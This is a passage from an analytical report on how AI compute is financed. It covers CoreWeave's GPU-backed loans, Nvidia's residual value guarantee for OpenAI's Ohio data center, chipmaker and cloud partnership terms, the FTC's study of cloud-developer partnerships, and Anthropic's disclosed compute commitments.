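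Data Gravity goes further and describes the whole series as an accidental controlled experiment, in which the customer and contract vary while the borrower and hardware stay roughly constant, but other things changed too. The 2023 loan also depended on an investment-grade customer, yet its estimated margin was about three to four times that of the March 2026 loan, so customer credit cannot explain the fall. Lenders had probably become more comfortable with a structure that was new in 2023. Insurers, which mostly cannot buy debt below investment grade, also joined the market once a loan had a high enough rating, and competition among lenders tends to lower margins.

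The evidence on contract length is weaker. The August loan had the same ratings and required coverage as the May loan, and CoreWeave again gave a guarantee. CoreWeave (2026) presented its shorter customer contracts as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand for chips. But The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that the banks first offered the August loan at a margin of 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points, no higher than in May. They had to raise it to 5.5 points, and reportedly let lenders pay only 97 cents for each dollar of debt. If lenders were repaid after three years on average, that discount would add roughly another percentage point a year to their return.

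Investors may have wanted more for the risk that customers would leave after three years, or may have become warier of CoreWeave itself. The company had $25 billion of debt at the end of March, and by August its shares had fallen by about half from their June high. In May, by contrast, strong demand had let the banks cut the margin by half a point during the sale, according to CoreWeave (2026). The extra point in August therefore cannot be attributed to shorter contracts alone.

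### What the chips would fetch

Data Gravity searched the August loan agreement for words a lender would use to value hardware. It found no uses of "appraisal", "residual value", "loan-to-value" or "remarketing", although "GPU" (graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI chip) appears dozens of times. Data Gravity concludes that the agreement has no mechanism for determining what the chips would sell for.

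The May agreement's definitions and lending terms fit this conclusion because they use the purchase price and the six-year formula, and not a market price. A server bought for $300,000 would count as $150,000 after three years, whether buyers were then offering $60,000 or $200,000.

But a word search can miss a mechanism that has another name. Data Gravity's list of missing terms also includes "advance rate", the share of an asset's value that a lender will lend. The May agreement's limit of 71.42 percent serves the same purpose, but is based on cost. So the lenders limited what they would lend against the chips but did not arrange to check the chips' market value later.

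They might have had trouble finding one. The broadest public record of used-chip sales that Data Gravity found covers three years and only 10,911 units, which sold for a total of $26.3 million, or about 0.3 percent of CoreWeave's March loan. The average price was $2,400 per unit, while the servers behind the 2023 loan cost at least $30,000 per chip by Data Gravity's estimates. Most of the recorded sales must therefore have involved older or cheaper chips, so they are a poor guide to what lenders would recover on recent ones. The record also omits private sales.

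Rental prices are easier to observe than resale prices, but they have been unstable. An hour on one chip cost about $8 in early 2024, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. An index of rental prices shows what a chip can earn for someone who keeps it running, not what a lender would get by selling it.

A running cluster is worth more than its parts. Data Gravity cites estimates that hardware two to three years old would fetch 50 to 70 percent of its original price as part of a running cluster, but perhaps only 30 to 50 percent if dismantled and sold in distress. A running cluster comes with a working network, a building with power and perhaps a paying customer, while a buyer of parts has to remove, test and reinstall servers designed for another building. These percentages are rough because so few sales are on record.

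This is why the lenders' claim on the borrower's shares is useful, although a buyer of the company would still need someone to run the cluster. Much of the advantage disappears if the customers have already left.

### A five-year loan behind a three-year contract

Suppose Birch Chips, the invented special-purpose company from earlier, bought 20,000 chips for $1 billion, using $700 million borrowed from Cedar. Birch repays $140 million a year for five years, plus 10 percent interest on what it still owes. Alder rents the chips for $350 million a year, or $2 per chip per hour, but has signed for only three years. Running costs are $60 million a year.

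In the first year Birch Chips has $290 million after running costs and must pay Cedar $210 million, which gives a coverage ratio of 1.38. The ratio improves as the debt shrinks. When Alder's contract ends, Birch Chips has repaid $420 million and still owes $280 million. In the fourth year it must pay $168 million, and whether it can depends on the next customer.

| Fourth year | Revenue | Left after running costs | Coverage ratio |
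|---|---|---|---|
| Alder renews at $2.00 an hour | $350m | $290m | 1.73 |
| A new customer pays $1.60 | $280m | $220m | 1.31 |
| A new customer pays $1.20 | $210m | $150m | 0.89 |
| The chips stand idle for six months, then earn $1.20 | $105m | $45m | 0.27 |

At a rental price of $1.60, Birch Chips can pay Cedar in full, but it would break a covenant that required a ratio of 1.35. Cedar could then demand new terms even though it had lost no money. At $1.20 the shortfall is $18 million, which a reserve like the one in the May agreement would cover, since it would hold about $19 million. Six idle months would leave a shortfall of $123 million. Birch Chips could therefore survive a large fall in rental prices more easily than a long period without a customer.

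Cedar could instead sell the cluster. At the prices that Data Gravity cites, a running cluster would sell for at least $500 million, and its parts for at least $300 million before the cost of removal, so Cedar would probably recover its $280 million. But the same fall in rents that would make Cedar need the collateral would also reduce its value. If rents had fallen to $1.20, the cluster would earn only $150 million a year after running costs. A buyer who expected to use it for two more years would then pay less than $300 million, and the parts might sell for much less than that.

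The instalments protect Cedar more than the chips do. If Birch Chips had repaid only $70 million a year and left $350 million until the end of the loan, it would still owe $490 million when Alder's contract ended. CoreWeave's filing omits the repayment schedule, which makes the loan much harder to judge.

Many of the contracts behind the August loan are likely to end in 2029, and CoreWeave's position then is hard to predict. In August 2026, Intrator said near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). Nvidia has promised to buy some of CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032. An earlier test will come in 2027, when customers' contracts from 2023 and 2024 begin to expire.

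### What a bank can control

In a loan like this, the bank's strongest control is over cash. It can stop CoreWeave from taking money out of the borrower, and after a default it can direct the money in the accounts.

CoreWeave also needs its lenders' agreement to change important terms or excuse a breach. Under the August loan, CoreWeave may renew a contract or rent the capacity to someone else only if it meets criteria in the credit agreement. CoreWeave may therefore not be free to accept a developer's offer to renew at a much lower price, even if it wants to.

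A sale could change who owns the cluster, but the bank would have little reason to change what the cluster does. The buyer would probably want to keep any paying customer. A developer should still check whether its contract would survive a sale.

The bank rarely controls operations. CoreWeave runs the machines, and its customers run their own software on them. A bank that has taken over the accounts might be able to stop the electricity payments, but this would cut off every customer in the cluster and could end their duty to pay. Even a bank that suspected a customer's model was dangerous would therefore have a financial reason to keep the power on. It would have less reason to object if the developer chose to pause the model, because the payments would continue under a take-or-pay contract.

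## Reading a chipmaker's guarantee, lease or investment

A bank that lends against chips gains power mainly over the borrower's cash. A chipmaker that helps a customer raise money can ask for things a bank has no use for, such as a promise that a data center will contain only its chips. Nvidia obtained such a promise in August 2026, when it guaranteed up to $105 billion of costs at a data center that OpenAI will rent in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia later published the form of the contract, with many figures and some terms removed.

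### What Nvidia has guaranteed

The landlord is SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Nvidia (2026) announced that SB Energy would build, own and operate the site, called PORTS-Pike, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. SB Energy needs to borrow to build it, and OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, as State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out. SB Energy would sign the lease only if Nvidia signed the guarantee, according to the form of guarantee that Nvidia (2026) filed with the SEC.

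The contract is a *residual value guarantee*, a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset ends up worth less than an agreed amount. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares it to a car lease. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia owes roughly the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers from a new lease or a sale, according to Nvidia's notice to the SEC (quoted in Universal Asset Owners, 2026).

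The guarantee covers part of the rent and power costs, but not the chips, for 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, about twenty times the capacity of the 200-megawatt campus described earlier. Nvidia owes nothing on a building until SB Energy has finished it and the lease has begun. This should start to happen in 2028, with the first of nine phases. After that, Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

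The $105 billion is therefore a maximum, not a forecast. Nvidia removed the loss formula from the public version and left out the schedule of guaranteed values, so outsiders cannot calculate what a default in a particular year would cost Nvidia.

The contract's name is slightly misleading. A promise about the value of buildings would normally apply whoever the tenant was, but this one takes effect only if OpenAI fails to pay or becomes insolvent. It also ends if OpenAI obtains a good enough credit rating. These terms fit well with State of AI's conclusion that the contract works as a substitute credit rating.

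### What Nvidia gets in return

For at least 20 years from the start of each lease, the site may use only Nvidia's designs for AI computing, apart from limited exceptions that Nvidia has not published. Each generation of equipment there could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, according to its blog post *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 75 percent in the quarter to July 2026. At that margin, one generation would earn Nvidia about $113 billion to $150 billion in gross profit, which is more than its maximum possible loss under the guarantee.

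This comparison makes the deal look better than it is if Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else. It probably could have in August 2026, when it reported supply constraints. The guarantee is worth most to Nvidia if chips are plentiful by the time the buildings open.

Exclusivity restricts OpenAI more than a large order would, because a developer that buys one generation of chips can choose another supplier for the next. At PORTS-Pike, OpenAI may replace its machines several times in 20 years and will normally have to choose Nvidia each time. It can still install other chips elsewhere, but the site's first 4.25 gigawatts are about a third of the 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment that it has committed or planned to use.

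Nvidia also has a veto over changes to the lease and the power contracts. OpenAI and SB Energy would need its written consent to agree on a lower rent or an earlier end date. If they went ahead without that consent, Nvidia would not be liable for the new terms.

The other half of the campus gives Nvidia further leverage. SiliconANGLE reports from SB Energy's filing for a stock-market listing that Nvidia may choose to support about 3.8 more gigawatts, and that OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia declines. Nvidia also announced a $1.5 billion investment in the landlord in August, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* puts its total commitment at $3 billion.

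OpenAI can end the guarantee by earning the required credit rating, by providing security from a highly rated bank, or by ending the lease as its terms allow. It is unclear whether Nvidia's exclusivity would end at the same time, because Nvidia removed the text that follows the exclusivity clause.

### Who decides after a default

A late payment alone does not oblige Nvidia to pay. The contract sets out several steps:

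1. SB Energy must notify Nvidia of a default by OpenAI. Nvidia may then put it right on OpenAI's behalf, but does not have to.
2. Nvidia's obligations begin if OpenAI is insolvent or still has not paid after the time allowed. SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and actually intend to do so.
3. Nvidia has a fixed period to check that these conditions are met, and pays certain costs in the meantime.
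4. Before that period ends, Nvidia chooses what happens to the site.

It has five options:

- **Assume the lease:** Nvidia, or a company that it names, becomes the tenant.
- **Require a new tenant:** SB Energy must make reasonable efforts to find one.
- **Start a sale:** SB Energy must put the property on the market.
- **Allow termination:** the lease ends.
- **Defer:** Nvidia postpones the choice for up to a year and pays certain costs while it waits.

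SB Energy may not end the lease until Nvidia has chosen an option. It must draw on OpenAI's deposit and any debt reserve before asking Nvidia for running costs. It must also pursue OpenAI's parent company and insurers while it claims from Nvidia. The filed form lets Nvidia choose between seeking a tenant and seeking a buyer, although Nvidia removed the detailed terms of each option. The Next Web reported, by contrast, that SB Energy has to look for a tenant before a buyer.

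The option to assume the lease is a *step-in right*, a right to take over another party's contract or operations after a default. It is more useful to Nvidia than it would be to a bank, because Nvidia knows which other AI companies need space.

### A default with invented numbers

Suppose Alder rents a data center from Elm, a landlord, for $1 billion a year. Fir, a chipmaker, has guaranteed the building on terms like Nvidia's. Alder stops paying with 15 years left on the lease, when the guaranteed minimum value is $9 billion. Another developer would rent the building for $700 million a year, and a lease at that rent is worth about $7 billion today. A storage company that needs no AI chips would buy the building for $8 billion.

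| Fir's choice | What Fir pays | Who uses the building |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the missed rent before the guarantee takes effect | The missed rent | Alder |
| Assume the lease and sublet | $300 million a year, worth about $3 billion today | The other developer |
| Require a new tenant | $2 billion | The other developer |
| Start a sale | $1 billion | The storage company |
| Allow termination | $9 billion, less whatever Elm recovers | Up to Elm |
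| Defer for a year | Perhaps $1 billion, then the cost of another option | Undecided |

A sale costs Fir the least, at $1 billion. But if the other developer would fill the building with new chips on which Fir earns $4 billion, Fir would require a new tenant, because it would then gain $2 billion overall instead of losing $1 billion. Elm ends up with $9 billion either way. Alder, however, has to repay whatever Fir paid, so it owes $2 billion instead of $1 billion because Fir chose the option that increased its own sales.

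OpenAI has the same duty to repay Nvidia. State of AI argues that this promise is worth little because it falls due only when OpenAI has just failed to pay its rent. That is a good objection if OpenAI is bankrupt, since Nvidia would then compete with other creditors. But a solvent developer might stop paying because it no longer wanted the site. The duty to repay makes this much less attractive, because the developer would still bear the loss.

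None of Fir's choices would give it Alder's model, but Alder could still lose the building and, unless it had room elsewhere, the power for its machines. If Fir took over the lease, Alder might have to bargain with Fir, its own chipmaker, to stay.

The public text of Nvidia's guarantee does not mention model weights, training data or safety tests. The guarantee therefore affects OpenAI's models indirectly, through access to the building and the choice of chips. It also gives Nvidia a financial reason to want those models to keep producing revenue, since OpenAI pays part of its rent from that revenue.

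### Equipment that Nvidia still owns

Nvidia expects to sell chips for PORTS-Pike, but the guarantee also sets terms for any equipment there that Nvidia still owns, such as chips it might lease to OpenAI. After written notice, Nvidia's staff may enter during business hours to inspect, remove or sell this equipment, subject to OpenAI's rights under the lease. OpenAI must pay to replace any that is lost or damaged, unless Nvidia caused the damage.

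SB Energy gives up any claim to the equipment, and its agreements with anyone who lends against the building must protect Nvidia's rights. A lender that took over the data center therefore could not keep Nvidia's chips as part of it. Conflicts over this often arise when one company's machines are in another's building.

The clause would not let Nvidia remove chips that OpenAI had bought. Anyone judging a similar deal should therefore check who owns the chips before relying on a right to repossess them. Inspecting the machines would not show which models they were running.

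### Other kinds of support

Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity supports the cloud company's income rather than a building. In July 2026 Nvidia had $36 billion of such commitments to AI cloud companies, typically for six years each. The cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia agrees to rent whatever capacity other customers do not take. The cloud company may withdraw the capacity at any time to sell it at a better price, and Nvidia may receive a share of that revenue.

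Nvidia therefore gets to use the chips mainly when few others want them. In a slump, it could become a major user of its own products, with the right to decide what runs on them or to look for other customers. It has warned investors that it may be unable to use or resell everything it has promised to buy.

In a chip lease, a separate company buys the chips and rents them to the developer. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has obtained chips this way. If the developer stops paying, the leasing company can normally take the chips back because it owns them. A chipmaker that has invested in the leasing company can order this only if its shares or contracts give it that right.

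Other suppliers have lent their credit to Anthropic. *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, did so in the summer of 2026, and compares the arrangement to parents co-signing the lease on a first apartment. The Next Web reports that Google made a similar arrangement for Anthropic in July. Google's position is more delicate because it trains models that compete with Anthropic's. If its contract included a right to assume a lease, as Nvidia's does, Google could take over Anthropic's capacity if Anthropic defaulted and use it for its own models.

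Some suppliers offer customers *warrants*, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, instead of credit. AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, has granted OpenAI warrants that depend on OpenAI's purchases of AMD's chips. Cerebras, a smaller chipmaker, agreed to grant Amazon's cloud business warrants for up to 2.7 million shares at $100 each, mostly in return for purchases well beyond an initial order. If the shares traded at $150, all the warrants together would be worth about $135 million to Amazon, much like a rebate on the chips.

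Landlords can also give warrants to their tenants. SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants in return for leasing a data center in Texas, and treats them as a discount on the rent, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*.

These forms of support give the supplier very different powers:

| Form of support | Power over the site | Power over the choice of chips | Power over the AI system |
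|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for a building, as in Ohio | A veto over lease changes, and the choice of remedy after a default | Exclusivity for 20 years, with exceptions | Indirect: the developer may lose the building after a default |
| Promise to buy unsold capacity | None, beyond using the unsold capacity | The cloud company must buy the supplier's chips to qualify | None over other customers' models |
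| Chip lease | Access to remove the chips | None beyond the leased chips, unless the contract adds it | The owner can stop a model on those chips by taking them back |
| Warrants tied to purchases | None | A financial reward for buying more | None |
| Shares in the developer or landlord | Through votes or contract terms, if any | Only if the investment depends on purchases | Through votes or board seats in the developer, if any |

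### A customer with power over its supplier

The customer can also be the stronger party. In December 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with Cerebras that restricts the chipmaker from supporting, collaborating with or selling certain products to named competitors of OpenAI. Cerebras disclosed the restriction in *Risk Factors* (2026), part of the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and warned that it could limit the company's growth.

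Cerebras had strong reasons to accept. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) puts the agreement at $20 billion, about forty times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. OpenAI could also receive up to a tenth of Cerebras's shares, and it could get much of that stake without spending the full $20 billion.

OpenAI has also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6 percent interest, which it may waive in some circumstances. Cerebras is to repay the loan over three years, starting once it has delivered the first 250 megawatts of capacity. If the agreement ends for any reason other than OpenAI's failure to remedy its own serious breach, OpenAI can take control of the account that holds the loan money and may demand immediate repayment. OpenAI can also end all or part of the agreement if Cerebras delivers late.

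After a missed delivery, Cerebras could therefore lose its largest expected source of revenue and its working capital at the same time. A bank would have similar rights over an account, but could not also cancel a $20 billion order.

The agreement makes Cerebras less available to OpenAI's rivals as an alternative to Nvidia, though it gives OpenAI no say over another developer's model. Amazon's provisional agreement with Cerebras also includes exclusivity terms. Finding out which suppliers a developer could switch to therefore requires checking what those suppliers have promised the developer's competitors, as well as the developer's own agreements.

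### Whether these deals prop up demand

Critics call this kind of financing circular because customers, suppliers and investors have stakes in one another. They worry that a failure at one could spread to the rest (Axios, *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*, 2026). Critics also complain that suppliers create some of the demand for their own products. When Nvidia announced a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, Kahn asked in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (2025) how much of the AI boom was Nvidia's own cash coming back to it.

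The companies had still not signed that deal in December 2025, according to *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (Roytburg, 2025). They later dropped it in favor of a plan for Nvidia to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, according to a Financial Times report repeated in eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet*.

The Ohio guarantee revived the dispute. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5 percent in a morning in July 2026 when reports put the guarantee at about $250 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Nvidia then cut the initial commitment to about half the site because investors worried about Nvidia's exposure, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

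Nvidia denies that the deal is circular. In a blog post, it says that OpenAI will pay the lease, and compares the guarantee to its own practice of securing scarce parts in advance. It argues that developers have plenty of customers but have grown faster than their credit ratings. Nvidia also says that another tenant could use the site if OpenAI left, because so many companies already run their software on Nvidia chips.

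Nvidia is largely right about the flow of cash. The guarantee gives OpenAI no money to spend on chips, and Nvidia pays nothing unless OpenAI defaults. But Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, so some of the money OpenAI spends on rent and chips may have come from Nvidia.

State of AI replies that the dispute is about whose credit made the lease possible, not who pays the rent, and that SB Energy would not have signed without Nvidia's. Nvidia says it supports such sites because customers' limited access to finance could slow its growth. The guarantee therefore seems to bring Nvidia sales that it would otherwise make later or not at all. Those sales are artificial only if the people and companies that use OpenAI's products never pay enough to cover their cost, and the guarantee doesn't show whether they will.

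Outside lenders could provide a better test if they risk enough of their own money. In August 2026 Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with large investors, aiming to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The investors are to judge the projects for themselves, but Nvidia may support up to 25 percent of the residual value of some projects, according to Fortune (2026). The more of a lender's loss a chipmaker covers, the less reason the lender has to check whether the customer's business is sound.

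The most doubtful part of Nvidia's case is the claim that it could easily find another tenant. State of AI points out that weak demand for AI would make OpenAI more likely to default and a replacement harder to find. Fir's loss would likewise depend largely on why Alder failed. If a competitor had taken Alder's customers, it might want Alder's building, and a new lease might be worth the full $9 billion, so Fir would pay nothing. If demand for AI had collapsed, a new lease might be worth only $3 billion, and Fir would owe $6 billion while its chip sales were also falling.

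Nvidia could probably survive a $105 billion loss, since it made $118 billion of profit in the first half of its 2027 financial year. But a collapse in demand would reduce its profits and the value of its $99 billion of investments in other companies, and would require it to buy more of the cloud companies' unsold capacity.

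## Reading a cloud contract

A cloud company keeps running its machines while a developer rents them, unlike a chipmaker that has sold its chips. This lets the cloud company see how much computing the developer uses and decide how much more to offer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in the developers that rent from them. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so the two companies' influence over it depends mainly on contracts for computing and finance.

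Most of these contracts are secret. The best evidence about them comes from a US government study, for which five companies had to hand over internal documents, and from the prospectus that Anthropic filed before listing its shares in November 2026.

### What the FTC found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer-protection law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it demand information about a company's business and relations with other companies for purposes other than law enforcement. In January 2024 it used this power to send orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents what its staff learned from documents up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025.

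The study covers three partnerships, for which the press and the companies had reported these amounts:

| Partnership | Investment | Cloud spending that the developer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75bn | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8bn | At least $4bn, before any promise linked to Amazon's latest $4bn |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55bn | At least $3bn |

The cloud companies received large stakes in the developers and, in several cases, a share of their revenue. Some of the five companies recognised that a cloud company might buy its partner outright, though others were less receptive to the idea.

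At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. A company spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI after giving up the observer seat.

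Microsoft and OpenAI made exclusive commitments to each other. Microsoft became OpenAI's sole cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. In return, Microsoft built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use.

Other terms required equal treatment, or *parity*. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, so a delay at the cloud company could hold up the release everywhere. The developer also could not keep substantially better models for customers who bought from it directly. One cloud company wrote that it had also sought parity in prices, features and marketing, but that does not show that it got those terms.

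The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, which the FTC staff call "circular spending". At least one cloud company had said publicly that it kept its investments separate from such commitments, but the internal documents suggest that several companies saw the two as linked. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. According to another document, if the developer failed, the cloud company could use the machines itself or rent them to others. Economists had long attributed this advantage in resale to suppliers.

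The partners also shared staff and information. At least one partnership provided for employees to work inside the other company, sometimes for most of their time, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one cloud company could see how many customers used the developer's own service and its weekly revenue. One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. All three cloud companies also develop their own models, so this information could help them compete with their partners.

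In return, the developers received scarce chips, technical support and access to the cloud companies' business customers. Some of their discounts were much larger than those cloud companies advertise, although other big customers may have negotiated similar ones privately.

Finally, the study found that spending commitments, exclusivity and software written for one type of chip make it expensive to switch cloud providers. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and a note in its public code suggests that it was still moving them 17 months later. The FTC staff also noted that developers could use Amazon's and Google's chips only through those companies' clouds. That is no longer entirely true, because Anthropic now leases Google-designed chips through Broadcom.

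### What the study leaves open

The FTC had to protect trade secrets, so its staff blacked out many passages and often wrote of "at least one partnership" without naming it. As a result, readers usually can't tell whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft held a particular right. The staff also did no formal economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They had no evidence from competitors or other customers, so they couldn't judge the effect on competition.

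All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the study, according to the FTC, but Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak objected to part of the text. Each issued a statement concurring in part and dissenting in part, and each joined the other's. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) valued the detailed account of the partnerships but dissented from the section on their possible effects, which covers access to computing and talent, switching costs and the flow of sensitive information. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, said by contrast that the study showed how such partnerships can create lock-in.

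The commissioners therefore disagreed much more about what the contracts might lead to than about what was in them. Holyoak also suggested later study of whether agreements between these companies restrict what people can say through AI products.

### How OpenAI left its exclusive cloud

Microsoft's exclusivity ended four days after the FTC published the study. OpenAI bought its way out in two steps.

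| Date | Microsoft's right | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Sole cloud provider | It had to run everything on Microsoft's cloud |
| January 2025 | First refusal on new capacity | It could use another supplier if Microsoft declined to provide the capacity |
| October 2025 | No right of first refusal | It could choose any supplier, but promised to buy a further $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services |

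A *right of first refusal* lets its holder take a deal before anyone else can. Microsoft's right can matter even if Microsoft never uses it, because other cloud companies have less reason to prepare an offer if Microsoft can take the business at the last moment, and because Microsoft learns what OpenAI plans to build.

OpenAI signed its contract with CoreWeave while Microsoft still had this right. Within a week after the right ended, OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. It later made its deals with Cerebras and for the data center in Ohio.

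In effect, Microsoft gave up the power to exclude other suppliers in return for OpenAI's promise to spend money with it. That promise was more than six times the size of Amazon's contract, so OpenAI gained a free choice of supplier mainly for the computing it adds as it grows. Microsoft also kept a license to OpenAI's models and a 27 percent stake, which NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reported that autumn. The FTC staff had worried that exclusivity could stop a developer from switching, but OpenAI's case suggests that a developer can negotiate its way out if it is important enough to its supplier and can promise enough future business.

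### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic never depended on a single cloud to the same extent. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. The terms below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except for Google's minimum, which the amendment raised from $114.5 billion.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
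|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn in rent | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not repair it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not repair it |
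| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft does not deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | After a serious breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | After a serious breach or missed delivery dates; either side can end most of it if Lambda does not secure a building in time |
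| AMD | Probably over $20bn | From 2027 | Only if AMD commits a serious breach and does not repair it |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums totaling $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. But it pays only as they deliver that capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so a late delivery delays both the supplier's payment and Anthropic's access to the chips.

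A supplier's title is a poor guide to how much it matters. Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider" for critical work in April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, but Anthropic's minimum spending works out to $11 billion a year with Amazon and nearly $17 billion a year with Google.

Neither Amazon nor Google can outvote Anthropic's founders. Amazon has no board seat or observer, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, and the blog thezvi notes that both companies get non-voting shares. The seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

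Amazon may own at most 12 percent of Anthropic and Google at most 14.99 percent, but each can waive its own limit. In October, Amazon already held about 9 percent, plus *convertible notes*, loans it can exchange for shares, worth roughly another 11 percent.

Conditions on future money may matter more than the stakes. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. Google has promised $20 billion that depends on performance targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts the amount that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion. Such conditions reward Anthropic for growing quickly without giving either company a vote on how it does so.

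The investments cover only part of what Anthropic has agreed to spend. Amazon had invested about $18 billion by October, so with the further $15 billion it could provide at most 30 percent of the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic must spend with it. (Mint instead reports $13 billion invested and an option to invest another $20 billion.) The rest must come from other investors, lenders and customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the customers can leave at any time.

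In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favor their own models. It adds that relying on a few partners could cause conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices because they also sell its models, which could influence how much capacity they give it. A prospectus has to list possible risks, so these warnings are not evidence that any supplier has acted this way.

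### Why the totals differ

Within two months, news reports put Anthropic's commitments at anything from $417 billion to $901 billion. They were counting different things, at different dates.

The lowest figure, $417 billion, covers agreements that Anthropic signed after the end of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* instead dates that figure to the last day of 2025. This is unlikely, because Business Standard reports that Anthropic had only $54.6 billion in non-cancellable computing commitments on that date.

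CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* used a confidential draft of the prospectus, and Tom's Hardware added up the deals in the October version. Anthropic first gave its own total in the November amendment, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $518bn (CNA) | Six suppliers in the draft, including $84.5bn for SpaceX's AI unit that Anthropic could largely cancel |
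| $542bn to $567bn (UA.News) | The $417bn, plus an estimated $125bn to $150bn for more Google-designed chips |
| $782bn to $807bn (Tom's Hardware) | All the deals in the table above at their October amounts, plus the same estimate for Google-designed chips |
| $895.4bn (Financial Express) | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases |

In the draft, Anthropic owed $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and $161.2 billion to Broadcom. These commitments total $413.7 billion, the 80 percent of the $518 billion that CNA describes as impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use. The contracts with SpaceX's AI unit and AMD make up the rest.

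Anthropic's own total is higher than Tom's Hardware's sum, even though it covers fewer kinds of deal. It leaves out the $125 billion to $150 billion estimate and the AMD contract because neither has a fixed price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The other seven suppliers in the table account for at most $644 billion of the $895.4 billion. The remaining $252 billion or so must come from other agreements, probably largely data center leases.

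Mint later gave a total of $900.9 billion. The total is based on a share price of $74, the midpoint of the range Anthropic set on 10 November, so it probably comes from a later amendment.

The minimums and exit terms are a better guide to how locked in Anthropic is to a particular supplier than these totals, which don't measure it. The most useful figure for judging whether Anthropic can pay may be the $69.8 billion due within 12 months, compared with the $131.8 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

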